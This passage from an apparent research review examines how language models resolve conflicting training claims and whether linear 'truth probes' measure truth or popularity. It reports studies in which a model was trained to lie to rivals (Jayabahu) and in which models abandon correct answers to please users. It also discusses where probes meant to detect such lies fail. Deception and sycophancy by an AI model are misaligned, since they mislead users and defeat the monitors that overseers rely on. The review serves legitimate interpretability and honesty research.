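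One variant suggests how evidence might help. Krestnikov added steps to the problems that checked results against another kind of mathematics, so that a false rule could conflict with other results. The right answer then beat a coherent error in 60% to 71% of pairs, compared with about half without the checks. Krestnikov did not measure the share in this variant, so some of the gain may be an artefact of comparing pairs. If the gain is real, it matters for popular misconceptions, which often conflict with other things people write. For example, the claim that we use only ten per cent of our brains is hard to reconcile with what doctors report about brain injuries.

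### Learning which source to trust

Nothing about the writer in Krestnikov's text distinguishes a right solution from a wrong one. Real documents have authors, and a model could learn that some of them are usually right. *Taken out of context* (Berglund, Stickland and colleagues, 2023) tested this by fine-tuning GPT-3, which means training the finished model further, on descriptions of 60 invented chatbots. Two invented news sources, TechNews and BusinessNews, gave conflicting accounts of what each chatbot did. For 40 of the chatbots, the text also included descriptions with no source, which agreed with one of the two accounts.

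The researchers then asked the model about the other 20 chatbots, for which it had seen only the two conflicting accounts. It gave the TechNews answer 98% of the time when the unattributed descriptions had always agreed with TechNews, 92% when they had agreed with it in 75% of cases, and 60% when they had agreed with each source equally often. The model had learned from one set of chatbots which source to follow for another set. However, the test only required it to recall the descriptions, and early attempts to make it act on the more reliable source's description were inconclusive.

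Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, tested whether a source's record changes how much a model learns from its later statements. They trained a model on statements that an invented name stood for a famous person, each marked with one of two meaningless strings of letters. Statements with one string agreed with the questions and answers elsewhere in the training text, and statements with the other did not. They then trained the model on new statements with each string, without questions about the new names. The model later answered questions about these names better when they had been introduced with the string that had marked reliable statements.

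The difference was small but consistent. It became noticeable at about a billion parameters and was larger in bigger models. Oddly, when the researchers asked directly who a name referred to, statements with a third string that the model had never seen before did better than statements with the reliable string. The researchers could not explain why.

Li, Cao and colleagues (2024) showed in *Formality is Favored* that "reliable" in these experiments means "in agreement with the rest of the training text". They fine-tuned Llama 2 on biographies of invented people, with the conflicting versions written in different styles. The model favoured facts from newspaper-style biographies over those from novel-style ones 64% of the time, and well-spelled text over badly spelled text 60% of the time. The preference for newspapers over social media grew with model size.

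Li and colleagues then added biographies in a neutral style that agreed with either the newspapers or the novels. When the neutral text agreed with each equally often, the preference for newspapers disappeared. When it agreed with the novels nine times out of ten, the model came to favour novels, even for people the neutral text didn't cover. The model apparently favoured the formal style because formal text usually agrees with other text, rather than because of the style itself.

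This is less circular than it may seem, because a source can earn trust on questions where most writers are right and keep it on a question where most writers are wrong. But these experiments didn't test that second step, because the trusted source was never outnumbered. On Berglund and Li's test questions, each source gave its version equally often, and in the Krasheninnikov experiment the new statements had no competing versions.

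### The persona hypothesis

Real text rarely comes with a label as clear as "TechNews", so a model has to infer what kind of writer produced it. In their persona hypothesis, Joshi and colleagues propose that models group similar writers into personas, one of which consists of writers who are usually truthful.

The arithmetic experiment described earlier supports this, both where the model succeeded and where it failed. In the version without a consistently reliable group, each of the main authors was right about some operators and wrong about others. The researchers then tested the model on an author who had been right about every operator seen so far. The model predicted that this author would get the next one wrong, because the most similar author in its training text had got it wrong.

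Joshi and colleagues also looked for personas in Alpaca, a version of Meta's LLaMA trained to follow instructions. A probe given only the model's activations for a TruthfulQA question predicted whether the answer would be truthful modestly better than chance, scoring about 65% on a measure that combines two kinds of error. The model had not yet produced an answer, so the probe must have detected something about the question, such as its style or a false assumption in it.

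Fine-tuning Alpaca on true answers to some TruthfulQA questions raised its truthfulness on the others from 32% to 58%, according to human judges. Fine-tuning on false answers lowered it to 7%. The facts in one question do not help with another, so the researchers conclude that fine-tuning made the model adopt a truthful persona. But "no" is so often the right answer in TruthfulQA that the model may partly have learned to reject whatever a question assumes. On 83 misconceptions from a different test, fine-tuning on true answers raised truthfulness only from 54% to 59%, well within the margin of error.

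The most relevant result for minority views comes from the small arithmetic models. Just before a model produced its answer, one probe recovered the true answer from its activations at least 92% of the time, and another recovered the false answer at least 79% of the time, whichever kind of author the equation came from. Probes for the answer to an unrelated operation succeeded no more than 48% of the time. The models seem to have computed both answers and then chosen between them according to the author.

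Pham, Borkakoty and Hou (2026), in *Where Knowledge Collides*, found something similar in larger models. They gave four models further training on biographies of 2,000 invented people, half of whom had a second biography that contradicted the first on one point, such as where the person had studied. In GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, the model's best guess became steadily more certain up to about layer 40, whether or not the model had been trained on contradictions. After that, certainty kept rising in models trained without them and fell in models trained with them.

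To test whether these late layers mattered, the researchers copied activations from a model that had seen only one version of each biography into a model that had seen both. Copying the most effective layer changed 21% to 67% of the second model's answers to match the version the first model had seen, depending on the model, compared with 14% to 43% for real-world facts. The researchers suggest that separate parts of the network may hold the competing facts. If so, a minority claim can survive training even when the model usually gives the majority's answer, though this wouldn't show that the model marks the claim as better supported.

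### True statements that occur together

The persona hypothesis relies on writers having something recognisable in common. Ravfogel and colleagues do not make this assumption. In the toy case described earlier, the only clue to whether the second statement is true is whether the first one is true.

Their simplest model, which has only one layer, uses this clue by comparing the first statement with what it has memorised. Suppose it reads "France, Paris" and must then give Churchill's nationality. The word "France" adds the memorised capital to the model's running list of numbers, and the word "Paris" subtracts the capital just read. If the two match, they cancel and leave mostly small numbers. The model then rescales the list to a standard overall size, which strengthens the prediction about Churchill when little else is left, so the model answers "British" with confidence. After "France,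 Rome" the numbers don't cancel, and the model is less confident. A linear probe can detect the difference between the two cases, so the model has a truth direction.

A truth direction could also arise from training on more ordinary text. Ravfogel and colleagues trained small models on simple English sentences about real people and places, again pairing true sentences with true ones and false with false, and the models learned to separate true sentences from false ones almost perfectly. In Llama 3 8B, adding the truth direction to the activations tended to make the correct ending of a sentence more probable, even when earlier false sentences had made it less probable. The direction therefore affects Llama's answers, but this doesn't show that Llama acquired it the way the one-layer model did.

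The researchers point out that their false statements were random, whereas real falsehoods follow patterns. The same difference mattered a lot in Krestnikov's experiments.

### Labels and disclaimers

If source matters, developers could help by labeling training documents with it. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) reports that models learned more from the same amount of text when each document's web address came before its text. It also reports that meaningless codes worked as well as real addresses, with an average test score of 56.7 for both. Apparently the labels only need to show which documents belong together. *Beyond URLs* (2025) reports that detailed labels for a document's origin or quality also sped up training, while coarse ones made no noticeable difference. Both papers measured general ability, not which of two conflicting claims a model came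 to accept.

A label can sometimes keep a false claim from spreading to the rest of a model's answers. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026), the training documents supported invented facts, such as the disappearance of Jupiter's Great Red Spot, and a tag stating the fact came before each document. With small training updates, the model accepted a fact only when the tag was present, but with larger updates it accepted the fact without the tag too.

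Labeling a claim as false in training documents is a surprisingly poor way to stop a model from believing it. *Negation Neglect* (Mayne, McKinney and colleagues, 2026) found that fine-tuning models on documents that flag a claim as false can make them believe it. *Believe It or Not* (2025) reports that disclaimers on false documents weakened belief in outrageous claims but had little or no effect on plausible ones. The models could easily identify the documents as false when asked, so they either did not use this ability during training or absorbed the claims anyway.

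These results make it harder to explain why models reject popular myths. If pretraining worked the same way, an article debunking the claim that people use only ten per cent of their brains could strengthen a model's belief in it. But fine-tuning on a concentrated set of documents may be a poor guide to pretraining, which also includes a lot of text about how brains actually work.

### What each account predicts for a popular error

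In the earlier example, 70 documents share one wrong answer. Even if the 30 correct ones come from writers who are reliable on other subjects, Krestnikov's results suggest that a model without clues about the writers would favor the wrong answer. The exceptions would be errors that conflict with enough other text, and perhaps errors like the one that made a single multiplication wrong.

If models learn to trust sources as Berglund and Li describe, the right answer could do better than 0.3 even when the question doesn't mention a source, though it is hard to say by how much. Models would learn to trust the reliable writers because those writers agree with other text, but most other text disagrees with them on this question. A model that reads enough about the question might learn that these writers are a poor guide to it, much as Llama 2 learned to discount newspapers. *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster,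 Gautam and Markert, 2026) found that repetition can outweigh credibility when sources appear in a prompt. Models favoured institutional sources until less credible ones repeated their claims.

On the persona hypothesis, the answer depends on who seems to be writing. Suppose that a passage has some feature, such as a careful scientific style, that is $k$ times as common among the 30 reliable writers as among the other 70. A model that reproduces frequencies within each group should give the right answer a probability of

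$$\frac{0.3k}{0.3k + 0.7}$$

This passes one half when $k$ is greater than about 2.3 and reaches 0.81 when $k$ is 10. The value is still 0.3 for a plain question with no such feature. The model would represent the expert answer and the popular one separately, but would give the expert answer only when something in the text called for an expert.

Recognising experts helps a model predict a well-supported minority view only if those experts disagree with the public. In the American survey, most people who had taken many neuroscience courses accepted the claim about learning styles, as did most of the public. Even if a model recognised these people perfectly and predicted that they would write what they believe, it would still predict the misconception. To predict the well-supported view, it would need to recognise a narrower group, such as researchers who study learning.

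The one-layer model is the least favourable case for representing expert views separately from popular opinion. It treats the most frequent answer as true, so it would classify the experts' correction as false and become less confident about whatever they wrote next. A larger model might avoid this by checking many statements in a passage instead of one. If nearly all the others matched what it had memorised, it could still classify the experts as reliable and learn that they differ from most people on this point.

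None of the experiments above tests these predictions directly, because none combines a shared error, a reliable minority and unequal numbers. Researchers could build such a test fairly easily from parts of existing experiments. For each invented fact, 70 documents could give the same wrong answer and 30 the right one, with the 30 written by authors who are right about everything else. Researchers could then ask the model for the answer without naming an author, and vary the proportions to see how large a majority the reliable authors' record can outweigh.

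Such a test would imitate a settled question, since the researchers would decide which answer is right and the reliable authors would all give it. On an open question, authors with equally good records disagree. Trust in sources, personas and the tendency of true statements to appear together would then favour neither side, unless one side's claims also fitted better with the rest of the model's training text.

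## Probes for truth and whether they measure popularity instead

Researchers rarely control a large model's training text, but if the model is public, they can record its activations and train a probe on them. Probes for truth often score above 90%, but usually on facts such as which country a city is in, which a probe for popularity would also get right. Researchers have tested several rival explanations for the probes' success, but mostly not popularity.

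### How to build a truth probe

Marks and Tegmark (2024), in *The Geometry of Truth*, set the pattern for much later work. They filled templates to make 1,496 statements of the form "The city of [city] is in [country]", 354 about the meanings of Spanish words, and 1,980 about which of two numbers is larger. They also made negated versions with "not" and joined pairs of statements with "and" or "or". They ran the statements through Meta's Llama 2 models and recorded the activations at the final full stop. They chose this position after an experiment with the sentences "The city of Toronto is in Canada" and "The city of Chicago is in Canada". Copying the activations there from the run on the true sentence into the run on the false one made the model more likely to label the false sentence "TRUE".

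Write $x$ for the activations of one statement, after subtracting the average over all statements. The simplest probe takes the average activations of the true statements, $\mu_+$, and of the false ones, $\mu_-$, and uses the difference as its truth direction:

$$\theta = \mu_+ - \mu_-, \qquad p(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\theta\cdot x}}$$

The probe classifies a statement as true when $p(x)$ is above one half.

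Logistic regression uses the same formula for $p(x)$ but chooses $\theta$ to minimise the average of

$$-\big[\,y\log p(x) + (1-y)\log(1-p(x))\,\big]$$

where $y$ is 1 for true statements and 0 for false ones. This finds a direction that separates the training statements well, which may not be the direction along which the model represents truth. Marks and Tegmark describe a case in which another feature varies along a direction that isn't perpendicular to truth. Logistic regression tilts its direction to reduce the interference, while the difference in means doesn't tilt.

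A high score on more statements of the same kind is weak evidence, so researchers use two further tests. In a transfer test, they train the probe on one topic and test it on another. In an intervention, they add $\theta$ to the activations of false statements and see whether the model starts calling them true. If $D$ is the model's average probability for "TRUE" minus its average probability for "FALSE", the size of the effect is

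$$\frac{D_{\text{false, shifted}} - D_{\text{false}}}{D_{\text{true}} - D_{\text{false}}}$$

This is 0 if the intervention changes nothing and 1 if the model calls false statements true as confidently as it does real truths.

### When truth and popularity agree on most items

Suppose that a test has 1,000 statements, and that popularity and truth agree on 950 of them. A probe that detects only popularity gets those 950 right and the other 50 wrong, so it scores 95%. A probe that detects truth, with a 5% error rate on every kind of statement, also scores 95%, but it gets about 47 of the 50 right. Overall accuracy is

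$$A = 0.95\,A_{\text{agree}} + 0.05\,A_{\text{conflict}}$$

so even a score of 97% is compatible with getting only 40% of the conflicting items right. A study needs to report accuracy on those items separately.

The same overlap affects what the probe learns. Suppose that a model's activations are $x = tu + qv$, where $t$ is $+1$ for a true claim and $-1$ for a false one, $q$ is $+1$ for a popular claim and $-1$ for an unpopular one, and $u$ and $v$ are perpendicular directions. This model represents truth and popularity separately and without error. If the two agree on a fraction $a$ of both the true and the false training statements, the difference in means is

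$$\theta = 2u + 2(2a-1)v$$

At $a = 0.95$ this is $2u + 1.8v$, a nearly equal mixture of $u$ and $v$. A popular falsehood gets a score of $-2|u|^2 + 1.8|v|^2$, which is positive whenever $v$ is more than about 5% longer than $u$. In that case the probe would classify every popular falsehood as true and every unpopular truth as false, although the activations contain the information needed to classify them correctly. Logistic regression would do better in this noiseless example, because it can only fit the few conflicting statements by using $u$. If $a = 1$, both methods learn $u + v$, and adding more statements of the same kind doesn't help.

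Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, shows this happening in a real model, with a different property in place of popularity. Each prompt states a secret bit, 0 or 1, which the model is supposed to report truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. With allies, the true bit and the answer the model is supposed to give are always the same, so a probe trained only on those conversations could be tracking either. Jayabahu trained Google's Gemma-2-9B with rewards until it lied to rivals every time. On conversations with rivals, the ally-trained probe had an AUROC of 0.006. AUROC is the chance that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 0 is a perfectly reversed ranking. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000 on the same activations.

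The better probe also had about twice as many training examples, and the model could have copied the bit from the prompt. But the experiment shows that a probe can seem to measure truth until it is tested on examples where the two properties differ, and that a bad score doesn't mean the model lacks the information.

### The case for a general truth direction

The best early evidence that models represent truth in general is that probes trained on one topic can work on another. Marks and Tegmark found that, in the Llama 2 models with 13 and 70 billion parameters, probes trained only on comparisons of numbers classified the statements about Spanish words with over 95% accuracy. The two sets of statements share little except that each contains both true and false ones. Probes also transferred better in larger models. In the 13-billion-parameter model, true and false statements separated in opposite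 directions for "larger than" and "smaller than", but in the same direction in the 70-billion-parameter model.

Marks and Tegmark also checked whether the probes were only detecting likely text. For statements about cities, truth correlated at 0.85 with the log probability that the largest model gave the text, and for Spanish words at 0.95. For the negated versions, the correlations were −0.63 and −0.89, since the model's most likely country after "The city of Paris is not in" is "France", which makes the statement false. They then trained a probe on 10,000 pieces of nonfactual text that ended in either the most likely next token or the hundredth most likely. This probe did well on the Spanish statements but worse than guessing on datasets where likely text tended to be false. Truth probes trained on both affirmative and negated statements didn't have this problem, so the models must represent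 something about truth beyond how likely a text is.

This check doesn't rule out that a probe is measuring popularity. "The city of Paris is not in France" is fairly likely text, but hardly anyone believes it. Negating a statement therefore reverses the relation between truth and likelihood, but the true statements are still the ones people believe. Marks and Tegmark acknowledge that their simple, uncontroversial statements can't distinguish truth from common belief.

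Marks and Tegmark's interventions also don't establish whether a probe tracks truth or popularity. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the difference-in-means direction from statements about cities and their negations had an effect of 0.85 when used to make the model treat false Spanish statements as true, and 0.97 when used to make it treat true ones as false. Logistic regression's effects were only 0.33 and 0.52, although the two kinds of probe were about equally accurate. But the direction for likely text, which isn't a truth direction, had effects of 0.70 and 0.54. Marks and Tegmark suggest that this may be because likelihood and truth are closely correlated in the Spanish statements. If so, a popularity direction could also change a model's answers on any test where popular claims are usually true.

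*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) extended the transfer tests to five kinds of truth in Llama 3.3 70B: definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics. A probe trained on any one kind worked well on the other four but did little better than guessing (AUROC of about 0.55) on two sets of lies. In the sycophantic set, the model abandoned its own answer to a science question to agree with a user who claimed expertise. In the other set, the prompt told the model to pretend to be dishonest, and the researchers counted *true* statements as lies because they went against what the user expected. A probe for literal truth ought to fail on that set, so the failure on the sycophantic set is stronger evidence against a general truth direction.

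When the researchers trained one probe on all the datasets together, it did well on all of them. They conclude that directions vary in generality, with some working in every domain and others in only one, and that poor transfer doesn't show that there is no general direction. They also found domain-specific directions by removing the general ones and training again on a single domain.

Success after joint training is weaker evidence for a general notion of truth than success in transfer, because the probe had seen examples of every kind of statement it was tested on and could have combined several narrower cues. Ying and colleagues consider this possible, partly because of an intervention on Llama 3.1 8B with 1,024 factual questions. Shifting activations along the narrow directions slightly raised the log probability of the right answer relative to a wrong one, by 0.05 on average, while shifting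 them along the general direction slightly lowered it, by 0.07.

None of the five kinds of truth separates truth from popularity, and two fit the popularity explanation fairly well. The ethical examples count as true when people generally recognise the behaviour as ethical, which comes close to defining truth as popularity. "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor" describes a fictional event, but people who know the story would accept it. A probe for what people would accept could therefore transfer across all five kinds.

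### What else a probe can pick up

Some probes detect only that two words belong together. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained probes at all 32 layers of Llama 3.1 8B. From layer 4 onwards, probes trained on affirmative statements about cities were almost perfect on other such statements. But between layers 4 and 10, they ranked negated statements almost exactly backwards. They presumably detected that "Paris" goes with "France" and ignored the "not". In the middle layers, the same method produced probes that handled negation.

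This kind of association resembles text frequency, so an early-layer probe would be a poor choice for studying minority views. Poulis and colleagues also tried harder tasks, such as checking how many of five cities are in Germany or whether a calculation with three operations is right. Probes could detect the truth of these statements only in later layers, and probes trained on simple facts transferred poorly to them. Judging an unpopular claim from evidence may well be more like these tasks than like remembering where Paris is. However, these statements are also about geography and arithmetic, where truth and popular belief agree.

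#### Familiarity

A probe trained only on true and false statements has no category for claims the model knows nothing about. In *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026) tested such probes on 16 models with roughly 3 to 14 billion parameters, using statements about cities, medicines and word meanings. They included statements about things that don't exist, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate." The probes often confidently classified these invented statements as true or false, even though the researchers had added a procedure that let the probes abstain.

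Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad built a probe that uses every token instead of only the last and has separate directions for "true", "false" and "neither". It transferred better between topics, and its "true" and "false" directions were not opposites. A low score for truth therefore doesn't necessarily mean that a model represents a claim as false. They suggest that contested claims may also belong in the "neither" category, but the only "neither" claims they tested were invented.

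The real statements in these datasets do separate truth from public opinion to some extent. Most people have no idea whether the compound PR-104 treats tumours, so a probe can't classify that statement correctly by detecting what most people think. But truth still coincides with text frequency, because medical databases assert the true statements and hardly anyone writes the false ones. The datasets also contain no false statements that many people believe.

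In *Representational Stability of Truth in Large Language Models*, Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025) tested how much a truth direction depends on what researchers label as true. They retrained Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad's probe on the same 16 models after relabelling some of the "neither" statements as true. The table gives the percentage of the probe's judgments about actually true statements that changed.

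| Topic | Invented statements relabelled | Fictional statements relabelled |
|---|---|---|
| Cities | 4.8 | 1.1 |
| Medicines | 12.2 | 1.3 |
| Word meanings | 40.6 | 8.2 |

The fictional statements came from well-known stories, for example "The city of Bikini Bottom is located in the Pacific Ocean." Dies and colleagues attribute the difference to familiarity. They argue that models have learned to separate familiar fiction from fact but don't consistently represent names that were absent from their training data. The invented statements about cities outnumbered the fictional ones by 1,752 to 700, which might explain part of the gap. The imbalance was smaller for medicines, with 1,000 invented statements and 804 fictional ones, so it can't explain much of the gap there. The fictional statements also had a more distinctive style, which may have helped the probe distinguish them.

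A claim can be familiar without being widely believed. Millions of people know of Bikini Bottom, for example, but almost none think it is real. The study separates familiarity from truth but doesn't vary how many people believe a claim. Its results still matter for minority views, because they show that a few labelling decisions can considerably change what a probe learns, and researchers would have to make many such decisions in a disputed field.

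#### Context and instructions

The sentences before a claim can change a probe's verdict too. Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2025), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, gave models a claim such as that New York's days are shortest in December, sometimes preceded by a relevant premise about the seasons. Let $p(h)$ be the probe's score for the claim alone, $p(h;q)$ its score after a relevant premise and $p(h;q')$ its score after an irrelevant one. They measured the error

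$$E = \frac{|p(h;q') - p(h)|}{|p(h;q) - p(h)|}$$

which is 0 if irrelevant text has no effect and 1 if it moves the score as much as a relevant premise does. For a logistic regression probe trained on Llama 2 7B without any premises, the average was 0.85 for unrelated sentences and 0.89 for strings of random letters. Training the probe on claims that followed premises lowered these to 0.56 and 0.43, still far from zero.

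It is reasonable for a probe's score to depend on relevant premises, and this may be evidence that the model represents truth. When Schouten and colleagues shifted a premise's activations towards "false" in Llama 2 13B, the probe's score for a claim that followed from it fell by up to about ten percentage points. The model apparently used the premise's position on the truth direction when it processed the next sentence. A probe's sensitivity to random letters counts against any stable interpretation of its score, since random letters affect neither the truth of a claim nor its popularity. The experiment did not test popularity.

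von Klinski and colleagues opposed truth to other properties deliberately, which is the method a study of popularity would need. In one test, earlier examples in the prompt rewarded wrong answers, so a wrong answer became the likelier text. In another, the model played a character, Nora, who privately believed that 7 × 6 = 13. In a third, the prompt asked for an answer in square brackets, and only the wrong answer had them. The researchers also had models answer questions as flat-earthers, medieval physicians and the like, then tested whether probes could tell these answers from correct ones placed in the same role-play. The table gives AUROCs for some of their probes on Llama 3.3 70B.

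| What the probe learned from | Wrong answer is likelier | Character believes wrong answer | Wrong answer follows instruction | Role-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple facts, stated in a chat | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 | 0.885 |
| Characters with a motive to deceive | 0.720 | 0.640 | 0.393 | 0.819 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 | 0.328 |
| Simple facts, plus questions the model was told to answer wrongly | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.976 |

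The probe in the first row uses a version of Marks and Tegmark's approach. It scored perfectly on the likelihood test but failed almost completely to distinguish truth from following instructions. The researchers' own probe, in the last row, was trained on examples in which the truthful answer was unlikely and went against instructions, so its perfect scores in those columns are not very surprising. Its 0.976 on role-play is more impressive. But on Google's Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe was almost perfect on the first three tests and scored 0.171 on role-play, so there must be other confounding properties not yet identified.

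Popularity could be one of them. The flat-earther is in a minority, and so is the character who thinks that the Moon landing was faked. On questions like these, a probe for what most people believe today would give the same verdicts as a probe for truth. (Probes trained on what people of a past era believed come closer to measuring popularity directly.)

The successes and failures of these probes are compatible. Familiarity, context and word association can't easily explain why a probe transfers from arithmetic to Spanish vocabulary, so large models probably do represent something that true statements on many topics share. The failures show that a particular probe may miss it or mix it with something else, depending on the layer and the training examples. But true statements on many topics are also widely accepted, and neither the successes nor the failures show whether the general direction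 represents truth or wide acceptance.

### Whether a popularity direction could pass as belief

Herrmann and Levinstein propose four criteria for treating an internal representation as something like a belief. *Accuracy* requires it to be right about settled facts. *Coherence* requires it to follow the rules of logic and probability, for example by not rating both a claim and its negation as likely. *Uniformity* requires the same representation to work across topics, and *use* requires the model to rely on it when producing answers. If a model's representations met the other criteria but differed from topic to topic, the model might still have beliefs in some sense, but researchers couldn't read them all from a single representation.

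In *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, Mendozza and Søgaard (2026) applied these criteria with linear probes. They report that accuracy was strong in large models and that shifting activations along the probes' directions reliably changed the models' behavior, but that coherence was only moderate. Probes trained on diverse data found consistent directions across domains, and the results were particularly encouraging for attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. They conclude that models can have beliefs according to some philosophical accounts of belief.

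These results don't settle whether the beliefs follow evidence or popular opinion, because the criteria don't require testing on claims where the two differ. A direction that tracked popularity would be accurate about uncontroversial facts and work across topics. It would also meet the use criterion if the model tended to give the popular answer.

Coherence may be a more useful test, because majority opinion can be inconsistent. Suppose 60% of people accept claim A and 60% accept claim B, but only 20% accept both. A probe that tracked popularity would call A and B true separately but "A and B" false, while a coherent truth probe would not. To apply this test, researchers would need surveys that asked the same people about both claims. Moderate coherence alone isn't evidence that a probe tracks popularity, since a noisy truth probe also makes inconsistent judgments.

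### What a probe study of expert minority views would need

Testing whether a probe detects truth or popularity requires, above all, enough popular falsehoods and unpopular truths, with survey figures for how many people believe each. Fifty such claims would be few, because a probe would have to classify at least 33 correctly to beat guessing at the usual 5% significance level.

Researchers could then estimate how each property contributes to the probe's score $s$:

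$$s_i = \beta_0 + \beta_E E_i + \beta_P P_i + \beta_F F_i + \varepsilon_i$$

Here $E$ is expert support, $P$ is popularity and $F$ is text frequency, which researchers can count only when the training text is public. If the model represents expert support separately from popularity, $\beta_E$ should be large and $\beta_P$ close to zero. But $\beta_E$ is hard to estimate precisely when $E$ and $P$ agree on most claims. If they are yes-or-no properties that agree on 95% of a balanced set of claims, their correlation is 0.9. The variance of the $\beta_E$ estimate is then $1/(1-0.9^2)$, or about 5.3, times what it would be if $E$ and $P$ were uncorrelated, so researchers would need roughly five times as many claims for the same precision.

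The training set needs conflicting claims too, as Jayabahu's experiment shows, while the test should use topics that the probe has never seen. The researchers should train another probe to predict the survey percentages and compare the two. Ying and colleagues found that one measure of similarity between probes almost perfectly predicted how well they transferred ($R^2 = 0.98$):

$$\frac{w_1^\top \Sigma\, w_2}{\sqrt{w_1^\top \Sigma\, w_1}\,\sqrt{w_2^\top \Sigma\, w_2}}$$

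where $w_1$ and $w_2$ are the probes' directions and $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the test activations. This is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test statements. If it is close to 1 for the truth and popularity probes, the study hasn't separated them. An ordinary comparison of the directions' angles predicted transfer much less well ($R^2 = 0.56$).

Each claim should appear in affirmative and negated forms, because true corrections of myths often contain a "not". Including some statements about invented things would show whether the probe gives confident scores to claims that the model can't have learned anything about. The researchers should also use the same probe for every prompt they compare. Most of the apparent variation that Jayabahu found across 14 versions of a prompt came from fitting a new probe each time. AUROCs ranged from 0.080 to 1.000 with new probes,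 but from 0.875 to 1.000 with a single fixed probe.

Intervening on the model's activations could provide the strongest evidence. If the model represents truth and popularity separately, shifting activations along the truth direction should change its answer to "Is it true that people learn better in their preferred style?" but not its answer to "Do most people believe this?" Shifting them along the popularity direction should change only the second answer. If either shift changed both answers equally, it would be hard to argue that the model uses two separate representations.

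All this is feasible for settled claims, but disputed claims have no agreed answers. For those, researchers could train the probe on settled claims and check whether its scores for disputed ones track expert support more closely than public support. Even a clear result would be ambiguous, because expert support is also a kind of popularity, and the minority of experts may turn out to be right.

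## Superseded beliefs inside a present-day model

In 1882 physicists generally thought that light travelled through the luminiferous aether, an invisible substance filling all of space. They were wrong, and a present-day model's training text contains both their theory and its rejection. Superseded theories are useful for testing truth probes because well-informed people once accepted them. If a probe's score follows what people have believed, it should be higher for the claim that the aether exists than for a falsehood that nobody in 1882 took seriously.

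Sturgeon, Africa and Black made this comparison in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (June 2026). They mainly asked whether a model that plays Darwin also comes to represent Darwin's beliefs as true.

### Sorting claims by truth and by era

The study has 15 personas. Ten are historical figures, from Herodotus and Ibn al-Haytham to Alan Turing and Richard Nixon, and five are character types, such as a Victorian spiritualist and a radio engineer of the 1930s. For each persona, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 120 statements in each of several categories, half about the persona's own field and half about the general knowledge of the period. The table shows the four most relevant categories, with a Darwin example for each.

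| | Darwin would have accepted it | Darwin would have rejected it |
|---|---|---|
| **False today** | Era-believed: the luminiferous aether transmits light | Era-false: the Sun orbits the Earth |
| **True today** | Era-true: species evolve by natural selection | Era-disbelieved: the continents drift across the Earth |

This repeats the two-by-two test, with past belief in place of present popularity. But the columns record a language model's judgement of what one person, Darwin, would have thought, which may differ from what the public thought. Most Victorians had probably never heard of the aether, so Darwin's presumed acceptance of it reflects expert support in 1882 more than popularity. Natural selection counts as accepted because Darwin accepted it, although many naturalists who believed in evolution at the time doubted that natural selection was its main cause.

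The researchers worked mainly with Llama 3.3 70B and repeated the key tests on Alibaba's Qwen 3 8B. Their truth probe was a logistic regression on the activations at each statement's last token. They trained it on 1,600 of Marks and Tegmark's statements, half of them true.

### A probe for what people once believed

Sturgeon and colleagues trained another probe to distinguish the era-believed claims from the era-false ones. Both kinds are false today. The probe was right 95.2% of the time, and its direction was almost perpendicular to the truth direction, with a cosine of −0.003. They conclude that what a persona would endorse is a property distinct from truth.

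The truth probe's scores are more informative than the cosine. They averaged +0.41 for era-true claims, −0.97 for era-false ones and −1.10 for era-believed ones. If the probe tracked past belief, it would have scored era-believed claims, such as the one about the aether, well above era-false claims, which Darwin would have rejected. Instead, it scored them slightly lower, by less than a tenth of the distance between the era-false and era-true averages.

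This is decent evidence that the truth probe doesn't track past belief. As with the flat-earth role-play, though, a probe for present-day opinion would give much the same results, since few people now believe that the aether exists or that the Sun orbits the Earth. Researchers could survey people today about the era-believed claims to find old errors that are still popular, since a few Victorian ideas about health and heredity have probably survived.

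### What a cosine near zero shows

Two random directions in $d$ dimensions typically have a cosine of about $1/\sqrt{d}$ in magnitude. Llama 3.3 70B's activations have 8,192 dimensions, which gives 0.011. (Sturgeon and colleagues put the figure at about 0.023.) A cosine of −0.003 is therefore to be expected from a probe for almost any property unrelated to truth, such as whether a statement mentions a river, so it doesn't show that this probe detects belief.

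Perpendicular probes can detect the same property. Suppose two numbers in a model's activations are both +1 for every true claim and −1 for every false one. A probe that uses only the first number and a probe that uses only the second have a cosine of zero, but they agree about every claim. Ying and colleagues found something like this in Llama 3.3 70B, where five mutually perpendicular directions each separated true claims from false ones well in every domain they tested. In the historical study, the two probes probably detect different properties, because the truth probe's scores barely differ between two kinds of claim that the other probe tells apart 95% of the time.

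### Wording or belief

The two kinds of false claim came from different prompts. For the era-believed claims, the researchers asked Claude for superseded theories and mistaken beliefs that were mainstream in the persona's time, giving phlogiston, the aether and miasma as examples. For the era-false claims, they asked for a mixture that included invented events from before 1882 and misconceptions already debunked by then. Both prompts required short, plain sentences without hedging, which removes some differences in style. A classifier could still do well by learning that sentences about substances and vapours tend to be era-believed, while sentences about named people and events tend to be era-false. The researchers describe the two kinds as matched by topic, but elsewhere they call the direction that separates them the "era-topic" direction.

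The usual check is to train a classifier on the words alone. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) counts a probe as evidence of information inside the model only if it beats both such a classifier and always guessing the most common answer. In *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026), a classifier based on word frequencies detected sycophantic answers with AUROCs between 0.84 and 0.97, and probes on the models' activations scored only 0.01 to 0.08 higher. Sturgeon and colleagues report no text-only baseline for their 95.2%, so it is unclear how much of that result comes from wording.

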